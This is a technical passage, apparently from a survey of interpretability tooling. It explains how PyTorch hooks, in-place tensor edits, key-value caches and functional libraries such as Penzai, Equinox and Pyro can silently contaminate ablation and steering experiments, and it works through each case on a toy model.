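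The documentation is inconsistent here. The page on the hook system has an example that scales gradients by 0.1 using `run_with_hooks` and leaves `reset_hooks_end` at its default. By the rule above, the library would remove the hook before any gradient existed. But PyTorch collects a module's backward hooks during the forward run, which suggests that removing them afterwards may be too late to stop them. A researcher who relies on either behaviour should check whether the gradient shrinks tenfold.

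### Does `run_with_hooks` remove earlier hooks?

The documentation also gives two answers on whether hooks added earlier are removed. According to the entry for `run_with_hooks`, "all hooks are removed at the end, including those added during this run", which implies that earlier hooks are removed too. In the entry for the context manager, the developers promise only that it removes the hooks it added.

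TransformerLens stores a context level with each hook, and `reset_hooks` accepts a level as an argument, so the library can remove the hooks added in one context block and leave the rest. `run_with_hooks` therefore probably removes only its own hooks, in which case a hook leaked earlier would survive the call.

Suppose a researcher with a leaked `add_two` hook runs a plain baseline, then zeroes h1 through `run_with_hooks`, and then repeats both runs. If the leaked hook survives, the measured effect is 10 both times. If the first `run_with_hooks` call removes it, the effect is 10 the first time and 6 the second, from identical code. The inconsistent result looks worse but is easier to notice. However, a call that removes the leaked hook would also silently remove any hook the researcher meant to keep.

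To check whether `run_with_hooks` removes existing hooks in an installed version, a researcher can attach a hook with an obvious effect, call `run_with_hooks` with an empty list, and then call the model normally. In the toy model, an output of 7 would mean that the hook was still attached, and 3 that it had been removed.

### Errors, interrupts and rerun cells

Removing a hook by hand works only if the program reaches the line that does it. Consider these three lines in a notebook cell:

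`handle = layer1.register_forward_hook(add_two)`

`y = model(x)`

`handle.remove()`

If the second line fails, perhaps because the graphics card has run out of memory, Python never runs the third. PyTorch's error handler runs any hooks registered with `always_call=True`, then raises the error again with every hook still attached. If the researcher presses the stop button instead, Python raises a `KeyboardInterrupt`, which this handler doesn't catch, so the handler doesn't run the `always_call` hooks either.

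The researcher's natural next step is to reduce the batch size and run the cell again. This attaches a second copy of `add_two` and reassigns `handle` to it. Both copies fire, so at x = 2 this run gives 11. `handle.remove()` then removes only the second copy, and every later baseline gives 7 because the first is still attached. The cell has finished without an error, and its last line is the correct clean-up, but the researcher no longer has a handle for the remaining hook. Emptying the private `_forward_hooks` dictionary or restarting the session would remove it.

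Python's `try` and `finally` prevent this at the cost of two extra lines, because code under `finally` runs after an error or an interrupt as well as after success. A `with` block does the same job with less to remember. Some libraries still leave the job to the user: mi-crow, for example, gives each hook an identifier and instructs users to unregister it when they have finished. Its documentation mentions preventing memory leaks as a benefit, but in an experiment the changed outputs matter more. (Notebooks hide other kinds of state too, and a later section covers the studies of them.)

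### Hooks in compiled models

PyTorch can compile a model into faster code with `torch.compile`. *Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025) explains that compilation happens the first time the model runs on real inputs. The compiler makes assumptions about the model and records them as guards, which PyTorch checks before each later call. If a guard fails, PyTorch compiles again.

By default, PyTorch sets no guards on a module's hooks, so hooks attached before compilation should work, but the compiled code does not detect later changes to them (Constable, 2023, *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, last updated January 2026).

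An ordinary ablation experiment can then give the wrong result whichever run comes first. If the researcher runs the baseline first, PyTorch compiles the model without a hook and ignores the zeroing hook added later, so both runs give 3 and the measured effect is 0. If the researcher runs the ablation first, PyTorch compiles the zeroing into the model. Removing the hook doesn't change the compiled code, so both runs give −3 and the measured effect is again 0. In the second case, the module's `_forward_hooks` dictionary is empty after the hook is removed, so checking it for leftover hooks won't reveal the problem.

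The effect might also appear partway through a dataset, because a prompt of a new length can make a guard fail and trigger recompilation. The new compilation should include whatever hooks the model has at that moment.

When the PyTorch developers chose this default, they acknowledged in *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default (#98371)* that it leaves "silent correctness issues" for users who modify or remove hooks later. They reasoned that most users have no hooks and shouldn't be slowed down by checks on every call, and that the simplest use, attaching a hook before compiling and never removing it, would now work without any setting. That is a sensible choice for most PyTorch users, but interpretability researchers, unlike most users, routinely attach and remove hooks.

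The warning that came with the change did little to help people who added or removed hooks after compiling. It appeared when someone registered a hook before compiling, which is safe if the hook then stays in place, and PyTorch had no way at the time to warn about hooks registered or removed later. An earlier commit, PyTorch's *Add dynamo config skip_nnmodule_hook_guards (#97830)*, had introduced the behaviour as an option for people who were sure they would not change their hooks after compiling.

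Researchers can restore the hook checks by setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False`. PyTorch then recompiles when the hooks change, but every call becomes somewhat slower. Jain describes other options that save time by skipping or filtering guards, and anyone who relies on the hook guards would have to avoid filtering them out. For most experiments, it is simpler to wait until the hooks are final before compiling the model.

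### Why researchers use hooks anyway

Hooks work on almost any PyTorch model without changes to its code. A researcher can download a new architecture, print its module tree, choose a layer and edit its output within minutes, which isn't possible with libraries whose developers rewrite each architecture by hand.

Hooks also add little overhead. PyTorch first checks whether a module has any hooks and, if there are none, calls the forward function directly. Each hook adds one Python function call, plus whatever the hook computes.

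Persistent hooks are useful because much existing code accepts a model but has no argument for interventions. A hook attached beforehand affects text generation loops, evaluation suites, and small helpers that print the most likely next tokens. To find out how a steered model scores on a benchmark, for instance, a researcher can attach the steering hook and run the benchmark's own script unchanged. TransformerLens also recommends persistent hooks for training, because training calls the model many times. However, the benchmark script will probably record its scores under the model's ordinary name, with no mention of the hook.

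Persistent hooks suit exploratory work because the researcher looks at each result before deciding on the next step, and can restart the session when something seems odd. The risk of leaving a hook attached by mistake grows when the researcher attaches and removes dozens of them in a notebook, then uses the same notebook to produce a paper's figures.

### From Garcon to TDHook

Later tools still use PyTorch's hooks but are designed to make them easier to place and remove. The hook points in TransformerLens were inspired by Garcon, an earlier tool from Anthropic. Hook points make the location of an intervention explicit, but they don't control how long it lasts, so TransformerLens needed other tools for that.

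TDHook, a library that Poupart released in 2025, organises its interface around duration. It works with any PyTorch model and needs only PyTorch and one other package. An intervention proceeds as follows. The researcher opens a run context, which is a `with` block that already holds the input. Inside the block, they state which activations to read and which to set, and TDHook registers a hook for each. The model runs when the block ends. TDHook then removes the hooks, and the researcher collects the saved activations through placeholders that it handed out earlier. (Describing operations before running them is called deferred execution, and a later section compares the libraries that use it.)

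TDHook's code removes a group of hooks when a `with` block exits, so a reader can see from the indentation how long the hooks were attached. Python runs the exit step even after an error. TDHook relies on this in normal use, because it can stop a run early at a chosen layer by having a hook raise an exception. It also has code to undo a context that fails partway through setup, written so that one failed clean-up step doesn't prevent the others. A researcher can call `disable_hooks()` to make a baseline run without leaving the context.

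TDHook also catches some faulty hooks. It checks the number of arguments when it registers a hook, whereas plain PyTorch fails only when the hook runs. TDHook also raises an error if an edit returns a different type from the original value, such as a tuple in place of a tensor. But it allows functions that return nothing, so an edit with a forgotten return statement still leaves the activation unchanged, without a message.

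Poupart compared TDHook with other libraries on installation size, speed and memory. TDHook took roughly half the disk space of TransformerLens, and it ran one attribution method up to twice as fast as Captum, a widely used library for explaining model outputs. Scoped hooks therefore need not be slow or take up much disk space. Poupart did not measure whether researchers make fewer mistakes with them. The reason to expect fewer is that an error between attaching and removing a hook no longer leaves it on the model.

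A scope also removes only the hooks attached within it, so a hook registered beforehand with plain PyTorch still fires inside the block. Misplaced code is another risk with any context manager. If a researcher uses `with model.hooks(...)` to zero h1 and indents the baseline call one level too far, the baseline also runs inside the block. Both runs then give −3, and the measured effect is 0.

TDHook's `prepare` function normally returns a context for use in a `with` block, which removes the hooks when it ends. With `return_context=False`, `prepare` enters the context immediately and returns the hooked model, so there is no block exit to remove the hooks. This is convenient in a notebook, where a `with` block can't span cells, but researchers must again keep track of which hooks are attached.

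## Overwriting tensors in place and the caches that carry a change onward

Removing a hook stops further edits but does not undo earlier ones. If the hook overwrote a tensor that other code still uses, that code reads the edited values. During text generation, the model also caches values computed from the edited activation and reuses them for later tokens.

### Two names for one block of memory

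A tensor's numbers are stored in a block of memory. Assigning the tensor to a second variable gives that block a second name without copying it. An in-place edit writes new numbers into the block, so the value changes for both variables.

Suppose a researcher steers the toy model at x = 2, where h1 is 3, and wants to report how much h1 changed:

`before = h1`

`h1 += 2`

`change = h1 - before`

The steering works, and the model's output rises from 3 to 7. But `before` is now 5 as well, so the reported change is 0. A researcher would compare h1 before and after an edit to catch a hook with a missing return line, but here this comparison makes a working edit look broken.

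Copying the tensor first, with `before = h1.clone()`, fixes this. Then `before` stays at 3 and the change is 2. Using `detach()` instead would not fix it. It returns a new tensor cut off from gradient calculation, but according to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, that tensor shares its storage with the original, so in-place changes to either one appear in both. A slice such as `h[:, -1]` also shares memory with the original.

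Overwriting a tensor in place usually loses the old value unless it was copied first. According to a comment in PyTorch's source code, reproduced by ezyang (2026), no tensor object represents the earlier state after an in-place operation, even though the gradient system still has a record of the operation.

Copying a tensor takes memory. In the PyTorch forum thread *What’s the difference between Tensor.clone.detach()*, a user put 100 million random numbers on a graphics card, which took 0.4 GB. Detaching the tensor added nothing, while cloning it raised the total to 0.7 GB (0.37 GB doubled, then rounded). For a model with 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, copying one layer's output for a 2,000-token prompt takes about 16 MB, and copying all 32 layers takes about 0.5 GB. The extra memory compared with keeping a reference is often less, because a reference also stops PyTorch from freeing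 the original. Copying only the edited site takes little enough memory to do every time.

The model's own code can also overwrite a saved activation. *Confusion about using .clone*, another forum thread, gives an example in which one activation is passed to two modules. The first module begins with an in-place ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros, so the second module receives the overwritten values. A researcher who saved that activation by reference for later patching would patch in zeros where the source run had negative numbers.

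### Editing a value and replacing it

Replacement creates a new tensor and passes it on instead of editing the existing one in place. In nnsight, `output[:] = 0` edits the existing tensor, while assigning to `output` itself "splices your value in", according to the nnsight project page.

The two can give different results when the model uses a tensor twice. In the simplified transformer layer from earlier, replacing the MLP's input with zero gives an r_out of 12, because the layer still adds the original r_mid. If a hook just before the MLP instead zeroes that input in place, it also overwrites the 12 that the layer was going to add, and r_out is 0. In-place editing is therefore one way to ablate r_mid itself with a plain hook, though someone who meant to change only the MLP's input would get the wrong experiment. (In a typical Hugging Face layer, the hook would go on the normalisation just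 before the MLP.)

A forward hook gives a third result because it runs after its module. According to PyTorch's older documentation, such a hook can modify the module's input in place, but too late to affect the module's computation. The MLP has already returned 6, so zeroing its input in place makes r_out 0 + 6 = 6. All three edits fit the description "zeroed the MLP input".

In-place edits can also break gradient calculation, which needs some of the original values. PyTorch often detects this and stops with an error. In the forum thread *How to modify forward hook output correctly?*, gggg111 ran into such an error, and another user suggested cloning the output, editing the clone and returning it. But the layer's output was a tuple, which has no `clone` method. An experiment that only runs the model forward doesn't trigger these checks, so the same overwriting goes unnoticed.

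### nnsight's advice on copies and tuples

The NNsight AI Agent Guide, which the library's developers wrote for coding assistants, lists the "before" error among its critical gotchas. Its example calls `.save()` on a layer's output, zeroes the output in place and saves it again. Both saved values are zero, because `.save()` keeps a value available after the run but does not copy it. The developers recommend `.clone().save()` instead.

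The guide contradicts itself on how to replace one item of a tuple. Under "Replacement", the developers present `model.transformer.h[0].output[0] = hs` as correct. Under "Tuple Outputs", they mark the same assignment as wrong, with the comment that it "replaces the whole tuple". Neither description fits ordinary Python, where assigning to an item of a tuple raises an error. Since nnsight gives the researcher the model's real values, an error seems the most likely result.

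The line is more dangerous when the layer returns a tensor, because it then causes the first-prompt error described earlier. GPT-2 layers now normally return tensors. The project's page for nnsight 0.6.2 describes them as returning tuples, but the page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, describes a layer's output as a plain tensor and attention's output as still a tuple. The current page does not include the disputed assignment, and its example zeroes a layer with `output[:] = 0`. Code copied from the older guide needs its output type checked before use.

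### What a hook has to return

PyTorch replaces a module's output with whatever a forward hook returns. If the hook returns nothing, PyTorch keeps the original output, including any in-place edits the hook made to it. Each hook in the table below is meant to add 2 to h1, which earlier code saved by reference as `before`.

| Body of the hook | Model output | `before` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `return output + 2` | 7 | 3 |
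| `output = output + 2`, then `return output` | 7 | 3 |
| `output += 2`, then `return output` | 7 | 5 |
| `output += 2`, with no return | 7 | 5 |
| `output = output + 2`, with no return | 3 | 3 |

The last two rows differ on tensors, though they give the same result on ordinary numbers. `output += 2` writes into the tensor's existing memory, while `output = output + 2` makes a new tensor and assigns it to the local name `output`, which disappears when the hook ends. The forum answer in *Modifying intermediate layer output using Hooks* also reassigns `output`, multiplying it by a million, and works only because the next line returns the new tensor.

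nnsight has the same trap. After `hs = module.output`, the line `hs = hs + 2` has no effect on the model until the researcher assigns `hs` back to `module.output`, but `hs += 2` takes effect immediately.

The TransformerLens list of gotchas says that returning `None` leaves the activation unchanged, which is true only if the hook has not edited it in place. The same list calls editing in place and then returning the tensor "the common pattern". This gives the right output but overwrites anything saved by reference. The habit may go back to older versions of PyTorch. *Modify output forward hooks* quotes code that stopped with the message "forward hooks should never return any values", which left in-place editing as the obvious way for a forward hook to change an output.

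### Saved activations: before or after the edit?

Libraries that save activations also differ in whether they keep the original or the modified value. nnsight's `tracer.cache()` keeps the modified value. In the guide's example, the researcher starts the cache, zeroes a layer and confirms that the cached layer is all zeros. graphpatch applies patches in the order the researcher lists them, so a probe placed before a zeroing patch keeps the original activation. "We cached layer 5 during the ablated run" could therefore refer to the activation before or after the ablation.

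In TransformerLens, the effect of an in-place edit on cached activations may depend on whether the library copies tensors when it caches them. Its `add_caching_hooks` function has an option for the device on which to store activations but none for copying. Moving a tensor from a graphics card to main memory creates a copy, but asking PyTorch to move it to the device it is already on returns the same tensor. If the caching hook only moves the tensor, the cache could be safe from in-place edits on one machine and share memory with the model on another.

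A short test shows whether an installed version of the library copies the activation into the cache or shares its memory. The researcher attaches a caching hook, then runs the model with a second hook that adds 2 in place at the same hook point. The caching hook runs first, so the cache receives the activation before the edit. In the toy model, the cached value would be 3 if the library made a copy and 5 if the memory is shared.

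Shared memory can also corrupt the source of a patch. In TransformerLens' patching example, the hook returns the cached tensor itself, so the model computes with that same tensor. Suppose the cache holds h1 = 5 from the run with x = 4, and a second hook steers by adding 2 in place after the patch. The first run uses 7 and outputs 11. The cache now holds 7, so an identical second run uses 9 and outputs 15. This drift occurs even if both hooks are removed after each run. Returning `target.clone()` from the patching hook keeps the output at 11.

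### How the key-value cache continues an intervention

Attention compares a new token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to determine how much of each token's value the new token receives. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains. After processing the prompt, the model needs to process only one new token per step.

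The key-value cache used for generation is separate from a dictionary of saved activations, although people call both "the cache". The source code comments in TransformerLens' test report, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, distinguish the key-value cache from the activation cache of `run_with_cache`.

Suppose a hook steers the output of layer 5 while the model processes the prompt. Layer 6 and the layers after it compute their keys and values from the steered stream and cache them. After the researcher removes the hook, later tokens still attend to the cached entries, so the steering continues to affect them. Keys and values in layer 5 and earlier are unaffected because the model computed them before the edit.

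The toy model can show the size of the effect. Let the prompt be one token with x = 2 and the next token have x = 4. The model stores h2 = 2·h1 as each token's value, and the new token receives the average of the two values. Without steering, the values are 6 and 10, and the average is 8. The hook adds 2 to h1:

| When and where the hook acts | Key-value cache | Prompt's value | New token's value | Average |
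|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | on or off | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Prompt step only | kept | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt step only | discarded and recomputed | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Both steps, every position | on or off | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Both steps, last position only | on | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Both steps, last position only | off | 6 | 14 | 10 |

The last two rows come from the same hook, but the cache, a speed setting, changes which tokens are steered. With the cache on, the hook steers each token when it is last, and the steered value stays in the cache. With the cache off, the model recomputes the whole sequence at every step, and the hook steers only the token that is last at that step.

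Caching also changes which tokens other position indexes refer to. For example, a hook that edits `h[:, 0]` is meant to steer the first token of the prompt. With the cache on, the tensor contains only the newest token after the first step, so the hook also steers every generated token.

Reusing a cache can contaminate a baseline much as a leaked hook does. Researchers and engineers often compute the cache for a long shared prompt once and use it for many inputs. If a steering hook was attached when the cache was computed, the toy baseline is 10 instead of 8, and the effect of steering both tokens appears to be 2 instead of 4. Inspecting the model would not reveal the problem, because it has no hooks and its weights are unchanged.

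Some methods use this persistence deliberately. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* adds vectors once to the cached keys and values of chosen tokens, to make a model reason in a more structured way, and then lets generation continue normally. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers only the cached values, using the difference between a "good" and a "bad" cache. Steering 12 of a model's 36 layers worked as well as steering all of them. According to the paper, no text could produce the steered cache. You therefore can't reproduce it from a record of the prompt.

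*Knowledge Packs* also tested joining separately built caches. On 200 questions that require linking two facts, Qwen3-8B answered 84.0% correctly with a cache from a single pass. Joining caches without correcting the token positions gave 78.0%, or 12 fewer correct answers, and joining them with correct positions gave 84.5%. The gap is modest evidence, but it is consistent with the stored keys' dependence on position.

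### Stating the cache and the generation steps

The statement "steering was active at step 2" specifies when the edit ran but not how long its effect lasted. The nnsight page for version 0.6.2 has an example that zeroes layer 0 "only on step 2", counting from zero. Step 0 processes the prompt, so step 2 processes the second generated token. With the key-value cache on, later layers store keys and values computed from the zeroed activation, and all later tokens can attend to them.

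It is also unclear which generation steps an edit applies to by default. According to a comment in the NNsight AI Agent Guide, edits inside `generate` apply to all steps, but the guide also has separate loops for that purpose. Code that reads an output once receives one value, so an edit outside a loop probably runs only at the first step. An edit placed after the open-ended loop `tracer.iter[:]` never runs, so the current project page recommends a bounded range such as `tracer.iter[:5]`.

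An intervention record for generated text therefore needs these details:

- whether the key-value cache was on, and whether it started empty (if not, how the researcher produced it and which interventions were active then);
- the steps at which the edit ran, with the prompt's step numbered explicitly;
- the positions edited at each step, counted in the full sequence;
- whether the cache was kept or recomputed when the edit ended, and whether the text generated up to then was kept, since a steered token remains in the input even after the cache is rebuilt;
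- for a direct edit to the cache, the layers and positions, and whether it changed keys, values or both;
- for every saved activation, whether it dates from before or after the edit, and whether it is a copy.

For the second row of the table, it would be enough to write: "We added 2 to h1 at the only prompt position in step 0 and made no edits from step 1 on. The key-value cache was on, empty at the start, and kept after step 0."

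## Functional interfaces that leave the original model untouched

Leaked hooks and overwritten tensors cause problems because later code uses an object that an earlier experiment changed. A functional interface doesn't change the original object. It can take the intervention as an argument that applies only to that call, or it can return a changed copy of the model. If the copy is named `zeroed`, the researcher calls `zeroed(x)` for the intervened run and `model(x)` for the baseline.

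When the intervention is passed as an argument, it appears on the same line that produces the result. With a modified copy, the call shows only a name such as `zeroed`, so the reader has to print the object or find the line that built it. But copies work better with existing code, because a benchmark script can run `zeroed` the same way it runs `model`.

### Penzai: the model as a tree of data

Penzai is a library for studying and modifying trained models. It runs on JAX, a numerical library whose arrays are immutable, so `array[1, 2] = 42` raises an error. The programmer instead writes `array.at[1, 2].set(42)`, which returns a new array and leaves the original unchanged. Penzai extends this style of editing to whole models.

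*Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) describes a Penzai model as a tree of layers, many of which are combinators that run other layers. For example, `Sequential` runs its children one after another, and `Residual` runs its children and adds their output to its own input. Penzai models have no configuration switches or run-time branching, so the tree matches the computations of a forward pass one to one.

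This makes r_mid easy to reach. The simplified transformer layer from earlier becomes two `Residual` layers in sequence, the first containing attention and the second the MLP. The addition, a bare plus sign in the Hugging Face code, is now part of a node, and r_mid is the value passed from the first `Residual` to the second. Inserting a zeroing layer between the two ablates r_mid and gives r_out = 0. Placing the same layer at the start of the second `Residual`, before the MLP, changes only the MLP's input and gives r_out = 12.

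An edit starts with a selector, `pz.select(model)`. The researcher narrows the selection to particular nodes by path, type or condition. In Johnson's example, `.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)` selects the softmax that produces the attention probabilities in every layer. Adding `.insert_after(some_new_layer)` returns a copy of the model with the new layer after each selected softmax, where it can read or change the probabilities. Other methods replace or remove the selected nodes.

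Researchers can also combine the two functional forms. By default, Penzai's transformers compute their own attention mask, which determines the earlier tokens each token can attend to. Penzai's *Guide* shows how to replace the masking layers with ones that expect an argument called `attn_mask`. The researcher builds the modified copy once and then passes a different mask in each call.

Penzai's companion tool, Treescope, prints the selection with the chosen nodes highlighted, so the researcher can check the site before editing. It can then print the edited model. According to Johnson, the printed text is enough to rebuild the architecture, including the edits. It describes the intervention less completely, because Treescope shortens large arrays to a small slice and a summary of their distribution, which does not identify a steering vector exactly. Treescope also prints a layer's class name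 and fields but not its code, so a layer named `AddTwo` that subtracts 2 would appear as `AddTwo`.

A researcher can compare two models exactly with `tree_equal`, which is documented in *Manipulating PyTrees* from Equinox, another JAX library. The function accepts any tree of JAX data and by default returns `True` only if the structures match and every number is equal. It does not report where two trees differ, so the printouts are still useful for that.

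### The toy model without hooks

With shortened names, the toy model and a steered version of it look like this:

`model = Sequential([AddOne(), Double(), SubtractThree()])`

`steered = pz.select(model).at(lambda m: m.sublayers[0]).insert_after(AddTwo())`

The second line selects the first layer and returns a new model, `Sequential([AddOne(), AddTwo(), Double(), SubtractThree()])`. At x = 2, `model(2)` gives 3 and `steered(2)` gives 7. A third model, built from `model` with a layer that sets h1 to zero, gives −3, so the measured effect of zeroing is 6. The steering edit cannot affect this measurement, even if the researcher has forgotten that `steered` exists, because `steered` has its own list of layers and the list in `model` never changed.

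In JAX, the edit also cannot change the saved "before" value. `h1 += 2` creates a new array and assigns it to `h1`, so a value saved earlier with `before = h1` is still 3, and the reported change is 2 instead of the 0 reported in PyTorch.

Some mistakes do survive the move from hooks to copies, and one new mistake appears:

| What the researcher does at x = 2 | With a hook | With an edited copy |
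|---|---|---|
| Steers by 2, then runs `model(2)` without cleaning up | 7 | 3 |
| Runs the steering cell three times | 7, 11, 15 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Runs it three times, but assigns the copy to `model` | does not apply | 7, 11, 15 |
| Forgets the return line in the edit | 3, no message | error |
| Builds the copy but never assigns it to a name | does not apply | 3, no message |

The third row most resembles a leaked hook. The model object is immutable, but Python still lets the researcher reassign the name `model`. After someone writes `model = pz.select(model)...`, that name no longer refers to the clean model, and the next run steers the already steered model again. Printing `model` would at least show three `AddTwo` layers.

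Unlike a PyTorch hook, the Penzai layer in the fourth row has no old value to fall back on, so it passes `None` to `Double`, which cannot multiply it. The last row gives a false null result because the researcher runs the original model while believing it was steered. Equinox's documentation includes this warning about the same mistake with its own editing function: "Make sure to use the return value from this function!"

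### Sharing weights between copies

A language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, so ten full copies won't fit on one graphics card. An edited copy in Penzai is a new tree with its own list of layers, but the unchanged layers use the original's weight arrays. Adding a steering vector of 4,096 numbers therefore takes about 8 kB of memory, plus a few small Python objects.

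Models can share an array safely if no code can overwrite it. But Penzai's parameters are mutable variables, so that an optimiser can update them during training. An edited copy refers to the same variables as the original. Suppose the factor 2 in `Double` is a parameter, and the researcher trains `steered` until the factor falls to 1.5. The baseline `model(2)` then gives 1.5 instead of 3, although nobody edited `model`.

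Freezing the parameters first with `pz.freeze_params` avoids this problem by replacing them with immutable copies of their current values. The developers suggest this step before low-rank adaptation, a method that trains small added layers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Penzai also has state variables, which hold saved activations and key-value caches and which layers usually update while the model runs. In the developers' example of saving activations, a new layer appends each value to a list. After two runs the list has two entries, and a researcher who reads the first gets the activation from the earlier run. A key-value cache computed under steering can likewise carry the steering into a later call, as in PyTorch.

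A method called `stateless_call` takes the current state as an argument and returns the output together with the new state, so a researcher can start two runs from the same cache. Random numbers can be handled in a similar way. A layer that stores its own random stream draws different noise on every call, but the researcher can instead pass in a stream built from a fixed seed, such as 42, so that readers can identify the noise from the call.

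Johnson's library is built around immutable trees, and its original design had no mutable variables in the model. It handled shared parameters and state by rewriting the model's structure at each call. The second version added mutable variables because they are useful for sharing parameters, keeping per-layer state and extracting activations.

### Replacing layers and weights

Equinox edits models with `tree_at`, which takes a model, a function that selects a node in it, and a replacement, and returns a copy of the model with the replacement in place. An Equinox layer's forward pass is ordinary Python code, so an addition inside it is not a node, and `tree_at` can't reach r_mid if the layer computes it there. To steer an activation, the researcher replaces a layer with a wrapper that runs the old layer and adds a steering vector to its output. This reaches the same places as a plain hook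 but leaves the original model unchanged.

PyTorch also has a functional form, *torch.func.functional_call*, which takes a module, a dictionary of parameters and buffers (other tensors the module stores), and the input, then runs the module with those values in place of its own. Suppose the toy model's second line is a linear layer, `layer2`, with weight 2 and bias 0. Passing 4 for `layer2.bias` gives an output of 7, the same as steering h1 by 2, and the module's own bias stays 0. If the first line is also a linear layer, passing a weight of 0 and a bias of 5 for that layer fixes h1 at 5, which is a patch.

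`functional_call` can still have side effects. In one of PyTorch's examples, a module adds 1 to a stored value each time it runs. With `functional_call`, the module's own value stays at 0, but the value in the researcher's dictionary rises to 1, so a second call with the same dictionary starts from 1. Because the function calls the module, hooks already attached to the module should still fire. A leaked `add_two` would turn the 7 above into 11. In an older version of the source code in Android's repository, the function swapped tensors, and even the Python class, on the module itself, although its interface looked functional to the caller.

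Models that use the same weights in two places need extra care. Some language models, for example, use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into logits. By default, replacing such a weight with PyTorch's `functional_call` changes both uses. In PyTorch's example, a module adds two tied values, both 1, to its input, so an input of 0 normally returns 2. Passing 0 for one of the values makes the output 0, because the other value changes too. With `tie_weights=False`, only one value changes and the output is 1. Equinox is stricter and rejects a model in which the same layer object appears twice, because replacing the layer in one place would leave the old one in the other.

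### Pyro's do-operation

In Pyro, a library for probabilistic models built on PyTorch, a model is a Python function that draws random values at named sites. In the documentation's example, the model draws `z` from a normal distribution and returns `z` squared. The call `pyro.poutine.do(model, data={"z": torch.tensor(1.)})` returns a new function in which `z` is always 1, so the result is always 1. The original function still draws `z` at random.

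This is a hard intervention in Geiger and colleagues' sense. Pyro also draws a fresh `z` as usual but does nothing further with it, so the natural value remains available for comparison. However, the unused draw keeps the name `z`, while the code renames the intervened value `z__CF`, so a researcher who looks up `z` afterwards may read a number that had no influence on the output.

Pyro warns that applying two do-operations to the same variable is "almost certainly incorrect behavior". Plain PyTorch gives no such warning when the same hook is registered twice on a module. The warning suits hard interventions, which overwrite each other, but researchers sometimes steer twice on purpose.

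Pyro's `do` can't express steering, because it accepts only numbers and tensors, and steering needs a function of the old value. Basis' *Design Notes* for ChiRho, a library that extends Pyro for causal inference, describe `do` as "too limited to be ergonomic" for most causal problems. ChiRho's interventions can also be functions from the old value to a new one, such as "add 2 to h1".

Pyro and NumPyro, its JAX version, intercept each named draw as it passes through a stack of handlers. The model's code can stay unchanged only if it already names the sites. An ordinary transformer doesn't name h1 or r_mid as Pyro sites, so someone would have to add them, much as TransformerLens adds hook points.

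### Rewriting the computation graph

The rust_circuit library, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, represents the whole computation as an immutable graph, so an edit produces a new graph. Its package page has no project description, so outsiders who want to rerun an experiment written with it will find no guidance there.

Graph rewriting can separate two uses of one value. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes a rewrite called Treeify, which finds every part of a graph whose output has several consumers and gives each consumer its own copy. An experiment can then feed a different input to one path through the network without affecting the others.

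In the simplified transformer layer, the MLP and the sum that makes r_out both use r_mid, which is 12. After the rewrite, each has its own copy. Zeroing the MLP's copy gives r_out = 12 + 0 = 12, zeroing the sum's copy gives 0 + 6 = 6, and zeroing both gives 0. With hooks and in-place edits, "zeroed the MLP input" could describe any of these three results, but now each corresponds to a different choice of nodes.

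Each attention or MLP component doubles the number of paths from input to output in a full expansion, so a model with 12 layers, which has 24 such components, has about 16.8 million paths. Researchers therefore group paths. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* gives the same alternative input to all paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis being tested.

### Edits to PyTorch models: copy or overwrite

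nnsight's `edit` offers both behaviours. In NNsight's example, the researcher opens a block with `with model.edit() as model_edited:` and zeroes the first layer inside it. From then on, runs of `model_edited` include the edit and runs of `model` do not. With `inplace=True`, the edit applies to `model` itself, and every later run includes it. A reader who wants to know whether a baseline was clean therefore has to look for that one argument.

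In-place edits can also accumulate. *In-place editor calls repeat when the modified model is run* (mitroitskii, 2024) reports that each in-place editing block added its logging call to those from earlier blocks, and that the model then repeated all of them on every run. The report covers only logging in a version from August 2024, so it doesn't show that steering vectors accumulate in the current release. It is a reason to run an in-place edit twice on a small example and check whether the second edit adds to the first.

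CounterGen's *Editing the Model* describes a similar choice for directional ablation. The library replaces chosen modules with ones that do the original operation and then project the result. It copies the model by default but has an in-place version to save memory. If the copy is full, a 14 GB model takes up 28 GB, so the safer default may need too much memory for the large models that researchers most want to study.

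Steering through a bias is another kind of in-place edit. The code in *Implementing activation steering* saves the original bias, overwrites it with one that includes the steering vector, generates text, and restores the saved value. A comment marks the restoring line as important. The new bias is computed from the current one, so a forgotten reset affects the next edit. In the toy model, steering h1 by 2 raises the second line's bias to 4. If the researcher then steers by −2 without a reset, the bias goes from 4 back to 0, and the output is 3 instead of the correct −1. The vector would appear to work in only one direction.

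A changed bias, unlike a leaked hook, persists when the weights are saved. A colleague who loads the file has no reason to suspect an intervention unless they compare its weights with the published ones.

The method works in fewer cases than a hook. It needs a layer with a bias, which rules out adding a vector directly to the residual stream in most models, and the vector can't depend on the current input's activations. `functional_call` avoids the overwriting by supplying the changed bias for a single call, and `tree_at` avoids it by building a second model with the new bias.

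### What functional design costs

The biggest drawback is probably limited model support. Most researchers use PyTorch models from Hugging Face, and plain hooks work on these without code changes, as graphpatch's documentation notes. Penzai supports Gemma, Llama, Mistral and the GPT-NeoX family, which includes Pythia. It can convert the Hugging Face weights for the last three, but it re-implements the architectures themselves. For any other model, someone has to rewrite the forward pass using Penzai's components and check that the outputs match.

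Some libraries that aren't functional also require rewriting the model. TransformerLens' older class did, and so does candle-mi, a Rust interpretability library with built-in hook points. nnsight avoids this by wrapping the Hugging Face model, and it still offers an edit that leaves the original unchanged. Choosing JAX does narrow the options, though. IRTK, a toolkit built on JAX and Equinox, has more than 170 analysis modules, but according to its description, an AI model wrote the first version and results may vary.

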